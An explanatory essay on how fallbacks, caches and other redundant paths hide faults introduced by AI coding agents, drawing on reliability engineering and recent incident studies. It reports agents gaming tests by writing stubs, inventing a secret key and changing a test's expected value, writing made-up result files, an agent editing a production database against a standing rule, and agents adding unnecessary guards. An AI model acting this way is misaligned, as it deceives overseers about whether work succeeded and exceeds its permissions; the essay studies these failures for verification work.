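# How fallbacks, caches and other redundant paths hide damage done by AI agents

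## What it means for a working system to hide a fault

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software through a harness, a program that runs the model's commands and returns the results to it. The agent reads the code, edits it, runs some tests and reports that it has finished. Before reporting, it usually does a self-check, in most cases by running the changed program and looking at the output. Someone else then has to decide how far to trust that check.

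Whether a working system hides a fault depends partly on how many ways it has of producing the same result. A web page may come from a server or from a cache, which is a stored copy of an earlier answer. A database may keep replicas that can replace the main copy. A program that cannot reach an outside service may use a default value, and an old version of a process may still be running next to its replacement. Engineers build most of these extra routes on purpose, to keep a service going when part of it breaks, and they work the same way when an agent causes the break. The output looks right and the agent's self-check passes, so the damage stays hidden until the extra route also fails.

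Reliability engineers found this problem in memory chips and radiation machines decades before coding agents existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the distinction in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is a defect in code, configuration or data, whether or not anything has visibly gone wrong. An error is the wrong value that appears inside the program when it runs into the defect. A failure occurs when the error reaches the point where someone uses the system, and the service departs from what it should be.

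Many errors never cause a failure. The program may never use the wrong value, or may overwrite it before using it. The system may also have redundancy that compensates for the error, even if nobody designed it for that purpose. Avižienis and colleagues point out that it is hard to build a system with no redundancy at all, and accidental redundancy can prevent a failure just as well as the deliberate kind.

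*Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) uses a flat tyre to show the difference between an error and a failure. A driver who notices the flat has detected an error. If the driver fits the spare and still arrives on time, the person waiting sees nothing wrong, because the spare has masked the error. If the driver arrives late, that person sees a failure. The tyre failed in both cases, but the failure of a part is only a fault from the point of view of the whole system.

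The primary path is the route a system is meant to use to produce a result, and an alternative path is any other route that can produce a result in its place. A fallback is code that supplies a substitute result when the primary path fails. A masked fault causes no visible failure because an alternative path produces the result instead. A latent fault is one that nobody has detected yet. (Saltzer and Kaashoek use "latent" more narrowly, for a fault that is not affecting anything at the moment.) The driver on the spare tyre has a masked fault, but it isn't latent because the driver knows about it. A masked fault becomes a problem when it is also latent.

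### Masking removes the reason to repair

People can learn from a failure that there is something to fix. When a system keeps working despite a fault, they usually don't get that warning.

Saltzer and Kaashoek tell a story they heard from Butler Lampson, one of the engineers involved. In the early 1970s, the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto built a computer named MAXC around a new memory chip. Nobody knew how reliable the chip was, so the designers added enough extra bits to each word of memory to correct any single wrong bit. The memory worked so well that the system never reported an error. Because of this record, the designers of the next machine, the Alto, used the same chip without error correction and kept only a simple check that could detect a wrong bit.

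After some months the Altos began to report frequent memory errors. A new text editor was filling the screen memory with more varied patterns than earlier programs had, and some of these patterns caused errors in the chips. So the engineers re-examined MAXC. Its circuits had been reporting every correction, but the software logged only the errors that the circuits could not correct. Once someone turned on logging for the corrected errors, the engineers found that MAXC's chips had also been failing occasionally and that the circuits had been correcting the errors. When they designed the Alto, the engineers had mistaken the reliability of the chips with error correction for the reliability of the chips alone.

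A masked fault also uses up the protection that masks it. In Saltzer and Kaashoek's model of a 32-bit word, each bit is wrong with some small probability *p*. Without correction, the chance of a bad word is about 32*p*. With correction, a word is bad only if two bits are wrong at once, and the chance falls to about 496*p*². If *p* is one in a million, correction reduces the chance from 32 in a million to about one in two billion. If one bit is permanently stuck at the wrong value, however, correcting it leaves no protection against an error in any of the other 31, and the chance of a bad word rises to about 31 in a million. Nearly all the protection is gone, but the output stays correct until a second bit fails. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal a "progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy".

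Testing the memory from outside does not help much, because a technician who writes data and reads it back gets the corrected data. Saltzer and Kaashoek conclude that tests of inputs and outputs do not reveal masked errors, and that any part that masks errors should therefore report each one. An agent's self-check is normally a test of this kind, so it would miss masked errors too.

### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

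The best-known case of a protection that hid a software fault involves the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the overdoses in detail.

Part of the Therac-25's software came from an older machine, the Therac-20, which AECL had built with a French partner. The Therac-20's hardware could work without a computer and had its own safety devices. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe settings, whatever the software did. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these devices in the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety.

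In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays where she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the software did not register edits, so some parts of the machine were set for electrons and others for X-rays. The patient was prescribed 180 rads but received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000, based on later simulations, and died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the first accident, the same keystrokes gave a second patient an overdose, which was also fatal.

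Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then wondered whether the Therac-20 the university used for teaching had the same bug. Ever since the machine had arrived, fuses and breakers had tripped whenever a new class of students started on it, sometimes three times in a week, and then not again for months. New students make a lot of typing mistakes and correct them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences went with the blown fuses, and that the cause was the bug from Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug that had killed people on the Therac-25 was "just a nuisance" there, Leveson and Turner write.

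The interlocks were not strictly an alternative path, because they blocked dangerous treatment without delivering the treatment by another route, but they hid the fault in the same way. There was a sign of the fault all along, but it looked like an electrical problem. Years of safe treatment on machines with interlocks were weak evidence that the software was safe without them, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the newer machine contained Therac-20 routines. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, so a module's good record in one system does not show that it will be safe in another. They also warn against blaming everything on one bug, since a different coding error lay behind the last of the six accidents. A coding agent can repeat the pattern on a small scale by copying a function out of a program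 whose other parts used to catch the function's mistakes.

### An invented shop

Suppose a web shop stores its prices in euros and shows them to American customers in dollars. To convert a price, the code first looks for an exchange rate in a cache, which keeps each rate for 24 hours. If the cache is empty, the code calls a live rate service and caches the result. If that call fails, the code uses a hard-coded rate of 1.20, which a programmer typed in long ago so that the page could always show a price. The live call is the primary path. The cache and the hard-coded rate are alternative paths, and the hard-coded rate is also a fallback.

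Now an agent breaks the live call while editing the code, perhaps to tidy up how it contacts outside services. To keep the example simple, the true rate stays at 1.08. The cache received a fresh rate just before the edit.

| Live call | Cache | Rate used | Price of a 100-euro item | Status of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | filled | 1.08, from the cache | $108 | success |
| works | empty | 1.08, from the service | $108 | success |
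| broken | filled | 1.08, from the cache | $108 | success |
| broken | empty | 1.20, hard-coded | $120 | success |

The agent loads the product page, gets $108 and a success status, and reports that the conversion works. The report is accurate, but the page would have looked the same if the agent had deleted the live call, so the check didn't test the code the agent changed. A day later the cached rate expires and the item costs $120, about 11% too much. Nothing crashes, and the status is still "success". A reviewer who opens the page now sees a reasonable price, and would have to know the day's exchange rate to notice the error.

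The cache and the hard-coded rate hide the fault in different ways. While the cache holds a rate, the price is correct and there is no failure. Once the hard-coded rate takes over, the system fails by showing customers a wrong price, but the failure is hidden.

### Gray failure

Engineers who run large cloud systems call the shop's state on the second day "gray failure". Peng Huang and colleagues described it in a 2017 workshop paper about incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the blogger Adrian Colyer reviewed the paper in *Gray failure* (2017). By their definition, a system is in gray failure when at least one application that uses it detects a problem while the system's own monitoring, the "observer", reports that it is healthy. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch differential observability. In one kind of Azure incident, a virtual machine had severe network trouble, but its regular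 "I am alive" signals reached the monitor through a local channel that did not use the network. The monitor therefore showed the machine as healthy until a customer complained.

Averages can produce the same mismatch. *Gray failures*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a hypothetical service with three client applications that wait 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds for an answer. An alarm goes off if the overall average passes 60 milliseconds. The first application's wait then rises 40%, to 70 milliseconds, but the average stays just under 60, so the alarm doesn't go off even though that application may already be giving up on requests.

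Huang and colleagues also describe how such failures typically develop, in a passage that *Gray failure* quotes. At first the system has minor faults and suppresses them. Its service then gradually degrades in ways that people outside can see but the observer cannot. Eventually the system may go down completely, and the observer registers a problem only then. A slow memory leak follows this course, as did the failure of an Azure storage server that was running out of capacity. Because of a bug, the storage manager did not detect the shortage and kept sending requests until the server crashed. The server rebooted and crashed again several times. The failure detector finally took it out of service, its load moved to the other servers, and they began to fail in the same way.

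The order is not fixed. AWS notes that a problem can go from gray to detected to masked and back to gray, and can return at any time until someone removes the cause. The shop follows the typical course, with a masked fault for a day and then a gray failure for as long as the hard-coded rate lasts. If another programmer deleted the odd-looking 1.20 as dead code weeks later, every price conversion would fail at once, causing an outage, and people would suspect the deletion rather than the agent's edit.

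The 2017 definition fits the shop badly because it requires some user to observe that the system is unhealthy, and a customer who does not know the exchange rate observes nothing wrong. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a paper about a memory system for AI agents, describes a similar problem: the part of such a system that learns can do nothing for months without any client noticing, because the memories it returns are still plausible. For someone verifying an agent's work, it is more useful to count any fault that harms users and that the monitors do not detect as a gray failure, whether or not the users have noticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) places 22 silent incidents from a single agent system in the gray failure tradition, including a fallback that ran for five days while nobody read the log line that recorded it.

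Huang and colleagues point out that a monitor deep inside the system may miss what users experience, while one close to the users detects problems late because it sits behind all the built-in fault tolerance. In the shop, a monitor that compared the displayed price with the market rate would catch the $120. But it would find nothing during the first day, when the fault is already there and the person who could most easily fix it has only just finished the edit.

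Murat Demirbas, a researcher in distributed systems, thinks that differential observability explains little. In *Paper review. Gray Failure*, Demirbas argues that gray failures come from gaps in the specification. If the designers had written down what healthy behaviour is, they would have built a detector for its absence. This is true of the shop, where nobody wrote down how far the displayed price may stray from the market. As general advice it is hard to follow, because formal specifications are rare in practice, as Saltzer and Kaashoek remark, and the missing line tends to be obvious only afterwards. Demirbas's other recommendation, never to mask a fault silently, is much easier to follow. Code that covers for a fault should also report it, which is also the lesson of MAXC. In the shop, this would take one line of code next to the 1.20 and someone to read the log.

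### Two directions of damage

In the shop, the agent broke the primary path and alternative paths took over. An agent can also break an alternative path while the primary path still works, which is harder to notice.

Suppose the agent leaves the live call alone and instead misspells the name of the constant that holds the 1.20. The page shows the correct price, $108, and stays correct for months, because the rate service is up and the program never reaches the misspelt line. Then the rate service goes down for an afternoon while the cache is empty, and the page shows an error instead of a rough price.

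The people who built MAXC and the Alto ran into this too when they put error correction back for the Alto 2 in 1975. This time they knew how often it acted. It hardly ever did, and they took this to mean that the chip makers had solved their problems. About two years later, someone found an implementation mistake that had disabled both correction and detection in one quadrant of every memory card. Saltzer and Kaashoek say the chips had also improved, which made the mistake even harder to see. Counting corrections had exposed the hidden faults in MAXC, but on the Alto 2 the count was misleading because good chips and a broken correction circuit both produce a low number.

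Missing backups are a common example of a hidden fault. In June 1999 the US National Archives lost about 43,000 e-mail messages from its own mail system over a weekend. It had a contract for daily backups, but the contractor's staff had never made any, and nobody at the Archives had checked that the copies existed or tried to restore one. As long as the mail system worked, nothing in its daily use showed that the backups were missing.

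Someone checking an agent's work may be able to detect a broken primary path because the alternative is running and can leave a trace, such as a log entry, a cached value with an old date, or a price that matches a constant in the code. A broken alternative leaves no trace, because its code has not run since the edit. To find that fault, somebody has to make the primary path fail on purpose and see what happens. Saltzer and Kaashoek recommend fire drills of this kind for backups, but they prefer designs that use every part daily, so that people notice a broken part before they need it.

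## Cases in which the damage stayed hidden

The fullest published record of hidden faults in an agent system comes from Wu, an independent researcher who runs a personal assistant built on language models. The assistant answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord, stores notes and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a digest every evening. It has been in daily use on a single Mac since March 2026. Wu develops it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, which works on the code as an agent. The assistant itself runs on other models, mainly from the Qwen family.

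### One agent system over eight weeks

The study covers 9 April to 2 June 2026. An incident counted if it reached the live system, if every automated indicator showed normal for some time while something was wrong, and if the two developers completed a full written analysis. Twenty-two incidents qualified, and they stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests (small automated tests of single pieces of code) and 827 further checks on its configuration and running state.

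Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The code was right, but the operating system or some other part of the environment behaved unexpectedly | 1 |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption, for example about where a file is | 4 |
| A layer of code swallowed the error, or passed it on without its cause | 5 |
| A language model (in one case a fallback script) turned an error or stray text into plausible false content | 4 |
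| Someone left out a step in running the system, or a diagnostic tool gave false reassurance | 8 |

Wu counts an incident as silent if the error never reached a person in a form they could act on. In many of these incidents, a message or report failed to arrive and no other path produced the missing result, so the fault was not masked. Wu does not count how many involved an alternative path. In the five incidents below, another path produced acceptable results for a while.

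### Five incidents in which another path took over

The fallback that ran for five days while its log line went unread began in a function that needed a registry file. The function looked in three places, but the deployment process had put the file somewhere else, so it switched to an unfiltered mode. A companion feature that should have recorded health scores never ran. The unit tests passed throughout, and more tests like them would have passed too, because their test folders were set up with the same wrong assumption about where the file would be. Wu does not say who eventually noticed.

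A weekly review job had a fallback for when its call to a language model failed. The fallback picked out lines mechanically and sent the user leftover headings instead of a review. According to Wu, the result looked plausible enough to get past a casual reader for weeks, although the summary table gives only hours to days for incidents of this type. The job's status file always recorded that a language model had produced the text, so checking it would have made a reader more confident in the output. The file could have exposed the problem at once if the code had recorded which path ran.

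The third incident began when an automated tool edited eight job scripts in one batch. It added a line to each that read a setting from the environment, but left out the import the line needed, so the line failed. The new code was inside a "fail-open" guard, which lets a job continue when a check itself breaks. The guard caught the error and skipped the new validation step in every script, so the jobs ran as they had before the edit. All tests passed, and so did the syntax check, which could not check the Python embedded in the shell scripts. The developers had fixed the same missing import in another script two days earlier.

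Running one of those jobs would have been a weak test of the validation, because a script with working validation and a script with none produce the same output unless the input is bad. Wu does not say whether a coding agent wrote or ran the batch tool.

In another case, the fallback itself ran out. The system normally sends requests to one main model, but after repeated failures a circuit breaker, a switch that stops traffic to a failing service, diverts them to another provider. When this happened during the study, the daytime jobs used up the fallback provider's free quota, so the evening digest had no model to write it and failed two days running. The developers' alert read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because three layers of code had each dropped part of the original explanation. The digest looked like the broken part, but it failed because it was last in the queue and the system, like the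 memory word with one stuck bit, had already used up its protection.

In the longest incident, by contrast, the primary path worked and the alternative was broken. For 60 days, the operating system denied a scheduled job permission to back up data to an external drive. The assistant worked normally, so nobody could tell from its answers that the copies were missing. The developers suspected and ruled out the drive's format, file ownership, access lists, a competing process, snapshot locks and a physical disconnection. They finally learned from the system's audit log that the job had failed because macOS does not give scheduled jobs full disk access by default. macOS had also been blocking the developers' diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the diagnosis software recorded as normal.

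Wu counts the 60 days as silence but elsewhere calls the same episode a 60-day investigation, and disproving the six wrong explanations took several weeks. Somebody must have known for much of that time that the backup was failing, so the fault went undetected for only part of the 60 days it was masked. The cause was a default setting in macOS, not an agent's edit.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

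Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into three layers. The trigger is the event that starts it, the amplifier is a design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it.

A nightly job that searched the user's notes for patterns produced a report of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that had not happened. The trigger was a malformed character in some scraped text, which caused a request to a language model to fail with a server error. The job's logging function amplified the problem because it wrote messages to the same output stream as data, so the error text ended up in a cache where the next step expected research findings. A model then looked for a theme in the cached text and wrote a confident analysis of the supposed crisis. The analysis read like any other digest, and the assistant sent it to the user as one. The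 most important part of the repair was a three-character change that sent log messages to a separate stream.

In the batch edit, likewise, the missing import was the trigger, the tool that copied the error into eight scripts was the amplifier, and the fail-open guard was the concealer. In the invented web shop, the agent's broken call would be the trigger, and the cache and the hard-coded exchange rate would be concealers.

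Wu concludes that developers cannot prevent every trigger, because there will always be another malformed character, but they control the amplifiers and concealers in their own code. Every repeat incident in the study followed a fix that addressed only the trigger. A reviewer of an agent's repair could therefore ask what had hidden the fault and whether the agent changed that too.

Code that hides errors is much harder to recognise in advance, since most of it is useful. One of the system's filters held back messages at night to keep the owner's phone quiet. During a nine-hour outage, it also suppressed the alarm on the developers' emergency channel. Anyone reading the code before that night would have thought the filter was sensible. Removing all code that might hide an error would also remove much of what keeps a service running.

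### Who noticed, and what the checks missed

A person found about 70% of the incidents by noticing something odd in what the assistant sent, such as a digest that seemed shallow, or by noticing that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Unit tests found almost none. Wu acknowledges that this contrast is partly due to how the study chose its incidents, because an error that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. The 70% figure is also rough, and it comes from a system with an unusually attentive owner, who set aside half an hour a week to read the output without writing any code. With a less careful reader, the same faults might have stayed hidden for longer.

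The figure of 4,286 tests dates from the end of the study. The system had 692 tests on 8 April, the day before the study period began, according to Wu's (2026) blog post *When Your Governance System Starts Auditing Itself*. The early incidents therefore got past far fewer than 4,286 tests.

Even so, 692 passing tests did not prevent the failure the post describes. Three scheduled jobs started without loading their settings, so the program fell back on a placeholder for the user's phone number. WhatsApp notifications failed for three days with no errors in the logs, and then the user remarked that no notifications about new papers had arrived. The program might have stopped with an error message if the phone number had been missing, but the placeholder looked like a number.

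Partway through the study, the developers reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the configuration and state checks in place before each one could have caught it. Those checks could not have fully prevented any of the 15, though they could have given partial warning of two. For 13 of the 15, the developers judged that the checks they had added since would do at least half of what was needed to prevent the same kind of incident from happening again.

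Neither result is surprising. An incident could enter the study only if the indicators had stayed green, so a score near zero was almost guaranteed. The 13 out of 15 comes from the developers' own assessment of checks they had designed for incidents they already knew about, and 67 of the system's checks later turned out to have been running empty code for months. The more useful finding is that in 12 of the 15 cases nobody had thought to check the relevant aspect of the system, so running the existing checks more often would not have helped.

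The study also covers only one system, on one computer, with one owner. The two developers classified the incidents themselves, and no independent person repeated the work. One of them was Claude, which also co-wrote the incident analyses, prepared the figures and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The study omits faults that were still hidden when it ended, so the longest durations may be underestimates. The analyses and code are public, so outsiders can check the counts, but they would find the explanations of cause harder to check. The percentages are weak evidence about other systems. The individual incidents are more useful, because a reader can look for a fail-open guard or a hard-coded status value in any code.

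### Two postmortems from Anthropic

A large company with many more reviewers and testers can miss the same kind of fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make resuming old sessions cheaper and faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program would clear the older reasoning once and then continue as usual.

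A bug kept clearing the agent's reasoning at every later turn. The agent continued working but increasingly lost track of why it had made its choices. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and used its tools in odd ways. The repeated clearing also stopped follow-up requests from using the cache, which would have reduced the computation they needed. Anthropic thinks this explains separate complaints about reaching usage limits too quickly.

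The change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and staff who used the product in their own work did not catch the bug. It caused trouble only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's engineers missed it even when they tested the builds meant for customers. Two other changes made the product worse for different users on different dates during roughly the same period, and at first the complaints looked like normal variation. Anthropic says users' reports and reproducible examples led it to the problems. It took over a week to find and confirm the cause of this bug, and released the fix on 10 April, 15 days after the original change.

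Anthropic does not explain how the display change suppressed the bug. The change was not a fallback, but it had a similar effect for the testers. The sessions they tried behaved well, but were poor evidence about the sessions in which customers were having trouble. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the same build as the public.

Anthropic also does not say whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty change, so the case is not evidence of how agents affect code. In a small test, it later asked two versions of its Opus model to review the change, giving them the other code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

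An earlier Anthropic postmortem, from September 2025, contains a clearer example of masking. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. One was a latent bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. It affected the model Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The fault had existed for much longer. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of the company's account, reports that a workaround from December 2024 had unintentionally masked a deeper fault in "top-k", the step that selects the most probable candidates for the next piece of text. The deeper fault began to affect answers after engineers removed the workaround on 26 August 2025.

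Deleting the hard-coded exchange rate in the web shop would expose the broken call in the same way. The accounts of the compiler bug give no evidence that an agent caused it.

Anthropic's tests of its own models had missed the problems that users were reporting. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a blog entry on the postmortem, quotes the company's explanation: "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". The redundancy here was in the model. If Claude makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the right answer, a test that marks only the answer records a success. The same could happen when a coding agent works around a broken tool to finish its task. Anthropic gave no measurements with this explanation, so it is unclear how much of the problem recovery hid.

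### Cases where an agent certainly caused the fault

For most of the incidents above, nobody has published who or what wrote the faulty code. Claude helped write the software in Wu's study, so it may well have introduced some of the faults, but Wu does not attribute them individually.

The one clear exception involves the assistant rather than the coding agent. After finishing a task, the assistant saved some notes in HEARTBEAT.md, which it treated as scratch space but which was a control file. Once the file contained text, the system instructed the model to reply with a code word whenever nothing needed attention, and another component deleted that word from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the user received an empty reply to every message. The assistant clearly caused the damage, but no alternative path hid it.

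An app for concertgoers, which its developer is building with several coding agents as a research project, provides better examples. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a background job that should change a concert's status from "scheduled" to "live" when the concert begins. Claude Code wrote the job in about an hour, and it broke seven times in its first thirteen days. Usually no other path took over when it failed. On the first day, for instance, the server had no time zone data, so the job skipped every concert. Meiklejohn repeatedly discovered such failures by opening the app during a concert.

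On 2 April, Claude Code itself acted as the alternative path, supplying by hand the result that the code should have produced. A concert had started but the app still listed it as scheduled, and Meiklejohn told the agent that the show was live on stage. The agent changed the status directly in the production database, despite a standing rule against doing so. This corrected the page, but the concert was also the only available test of the repaired job, and after the manual change nobody could tell whether the repair would have worked. The same function broke three more times that evening.

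The repairs that evening also added a fallback. Of the 684 scheduled concerts in the database, 176 had no start time. The job had been skipping these, but after the repairs it assumed they started at 7 pm. Meanwhile Cursor, another AI coding tool, had written a database update that added eight concerts under slightly different venue names. One was the next evening's concert, which was already in the database under the venue's usual name.

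On 3 April the job found both entries. The duplicate had no start time, so the job used the default and made it live at 7 pm. The real entry was due at 7.30. People who had signed up for the real one received no notification, and the live chat opened on a page with no attendees. Meiklejohn noticed that evening and found the cause in about twenty minutes. The database contained 288 duplicates, which had built up over several weeks.

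Before the fallback existed, the job would have skipped the duplicate because it had no start time. The default made the incomplete entry look usable, and the wrong concert went live without an error. The default hid the fault from the software, but users could see almost immediately that something was wrong, so this was closer to a gray failure than to a masked fault.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, adds that the day after an emergency repair, Claude copied one of the job's bugs into a companion feature and undid part of the repair in the same change. The two posts differ on whether the original job logged its errors. A logged error would at least have left something to find. Meiklejohn's incident log lists 13 of 64 incidents as hidden or swallowed failures, but the agent writes the entries itself, the categories overlap, and most of the examples in the posts involve no alternative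 path.

Few published cases show both that an agent caused a fault and that an alternative path hid it. The two best examples here come from the same small app, and neither fault stayed hidden for long. Larger studies have not supplied more such cases. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which code passed its tests but lacked necessary security. It did not separate out faults hidden by an alternative path.

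The small number of cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. People can report a masked fault only after finding it, and even then, as with the Claude Code bug, the report may leave out whether an agent wrote the code.

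## Finding the fallbacks an agent has written and deciding which to keep

The fallbacks in the invented web shop existed before the agent started work. In the concert app, a repair added a fallback that assumes a start time of 7 pm. Programmers who use coding agents complain that when they ask for one way of producing a result, they constantly get two, the second of which runs if the first fails. So an agent may write both a faulty primary path and the fallback that hides the fault.

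### Code that nobody asked for

In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the programmer Sean Goedecke describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to group a wiki's pages by topic. A natural tool for this is the Louvain method, which treats the pages as a network and looks for clusters with many links inside them and few links out. An agent given a job like this will usually write the Louvain code and then add a simpler fallback in case it fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. Pages whose names start with the same word often share a topic, so the alphabetical groups can look reasonable, and someone checking them may not know whether the Louvain code has ever run.

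Goedecke has seen the same thing in Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot. The agents give an app a hard-coded reply for when its request to an AI model fails. They make a program that collects data from an outside service fill the gaps with placeholder data, and they back up a clever spam detector with a basic keyword check. Goedecke objects to this most in prototypes, which people build to find out whether an idea works. People rarely read a prototype's code line by line, so a benchmark may measure the fallback instead of the idea.

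In November 2025, researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab tested five coding tools by building more than 15 applications with them. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns and published the results in January 2026. One application was a journal with a button meant to summarise the day's entry. The agent needed a key for the AI service that writes the summaries, and it made up a placeholder instead of asking the user for a real one. The call to the service failed, and the app showed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". A user who had had a good day might have mistaken it for a real summary.

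The primary path in that app had never worked, so there was no earlier summary to compare with. The web shop had an old version for comparison because the cache and the constant hid the failure of something that used to work.

DAPLab also describes a version of the journal in which the code caught the error and wrote it to the browser's developer console, while the screen stayed on "Generating…". This failure is easier to notice. DAPLab concludes that agents prioritize code that runs over code that is correct. It gives no rates, so the study shows that these failures happen in popular tools but not how often.

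Many fallbacks are only a line or two long. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, shows a function that reads a number from a database, catches any error, logs a warning and returns 0. Code that calls the function can't distinguish a real 0 from a lost connection. If the programmer has misspelt the table's name, the function returns 0 every time, and a test that checks only that the result is a number will pass. The post also criticizes default values for dictionary entries that should always exist.

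Agents can even invent a whole package. For *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small projects whose tests needed a package that the agent could not legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a private server. In almost all the first runs, the agent wrote a stub, an imitation with none of the real functions, and the tests passed. Matter also added a security check to an existing open-source project and withheld the secret key that the check needed. The agent looked for the key, tried to guess it, invented one, wrote a package that returned the invented key, and changed the expected value in the test to match.

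### How common it is

The most direct measurement comes from *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which describes a scanner for code that conceals its own failures. The scanner parses Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files and applies fixed rules, so it gives the same result every time. Of its 15 checks, 13 run automatically. One check looks for code that returns a success status after an operation has failed, another for error handlers that catch everything, and another for fallbacks scattered through a program.

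In the largest comparison, Parris scanned 955 files from a public collection of changes made by coding agents and 955 files written by people, matched by language and size. The agents' files had 415 high-severity findings (0.435 per file) and the people's files had 231 (0.242 per file), so the agents' rate was 1.8 times as high. It was higher in all three languages.

Parris found almost no difference in fallbacks in the narrow sense. The fallback check failed 33 times on the agents' files and 35 times on the people's. These failures don't count towards the headline figure, because the scanner rates scattered fallbacks as low severity. The biggest gap was in error handling, with 263 failures on the agents' files and 185 on the people's. AIRA is therefore evidence that agents drop errors more often than people do, but not that they write more substitute algorithms or placeholder data. A rule-based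 scanner may be bad at recognising those, since a substitute such as alphabetical grouping parses as ordinary code.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Parris did not match the files by what the programs do, and some kinds of program have far more errors to handle than others. The agents' files came from 135 repositories and the human-written files from 279, so the habits of a few projects affect the agents' results more. A few files can also skew the totals. In an earlier pilot with 300 files on each side, one human-written TypeScript file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in its group. The pilot found a smaller excess, 1.32 times, and none in Python.

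*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the matching problem by giving agents two versions of the same task that differed in one fact. For instance, the code in one version might show that a certain failure cannot happen, perhaps because the type system already excludes bad input, while the other version leaves that fact out. A guard or fallback against the failure is unnecessary in the first version and may be sensible in the second. Luo and colleagues wrote 200 such pairs and ran eight recent models on them, for a total of 9,600 runs.

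Depending on the model, agents took precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of the runs where the evidence showed they were unnecessary. The figures include repeated tests, backups and needless questions to the user. In the tasks closest to this section's subject, where the failure could not happen, agents guarded against it in 30.2% of runs on average, compared with 39.2% when the evidence of this was missing, so the evidence made only a modest difference.

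Tests did little to reveal unnecessary precautions, since 92.7% of the runs containing them passed. Experienced developers were better at spotting them. In the group where the failure was impossible, they would have accepted 45% of the runs with unnecessary precautions without changes, compared with 78% of the other runs. An unnecessary guard can still report the error, though, so the benchmark measures more than the habit of hiding errors.

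### Why agents might do this

The usual explanation is that training rewards code that runs. Developers improve coding models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many programs, a grader scores them, and training makes the choices behind high scores more likely. The score typically comes from running tests, according to *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). If a bug makes a function crash, every test that uses the function fails. A fallback lets the function return something instead, which is enough to pass the less demanding tests. After enough rounds of training, the model may add fallbacks routinely, even where nobody wants them.

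Parris calls this the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis and puts more weight on human raters, who may score a crash lower than a poor result. Goedecke's best guess is reinforcement learning. The LessWrong post states it as fact without evidence. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wondered what laboratories were doing in reinforcement learning to make models "mortally terrified of exceptions".

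*ParanoiaEval* offers some indirect support. Its lowest and highest rates, 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58.7% for Claude Opus 5, both came from models running in Claude Code. Since the harness was the same, most of the difference presumably comes from how Anthropic made the models. The cause could be the reward or the training text. People also write code that drops errors, as the 185 failures in AIRA's human-written files show, and a model could have learned the habit from such code.

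Other experiments changed the behaviour without retraining. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) gave two small Qwen models coding tasks that needed data they were forbidden to access, and varied how the system delivered the error. When an added layer delivered it, the agents reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a result file. Without that layer, one model wrote a made-up result file in two of six runs and the other in three of six.

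Matter got a similar result by changing the instructions. It tested two existing harnesses, SetupX and Repo2Run. In SetupX, all 16 runs without a rule against stubs ended with an invented package, and 15 of 24 still did with the rule in the prompt. Matter then built a simpler harness that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, and none of 16 runs invented anything. The same remedy worked in Repo2Run only after a new prompt put less emphasis on passing tests.

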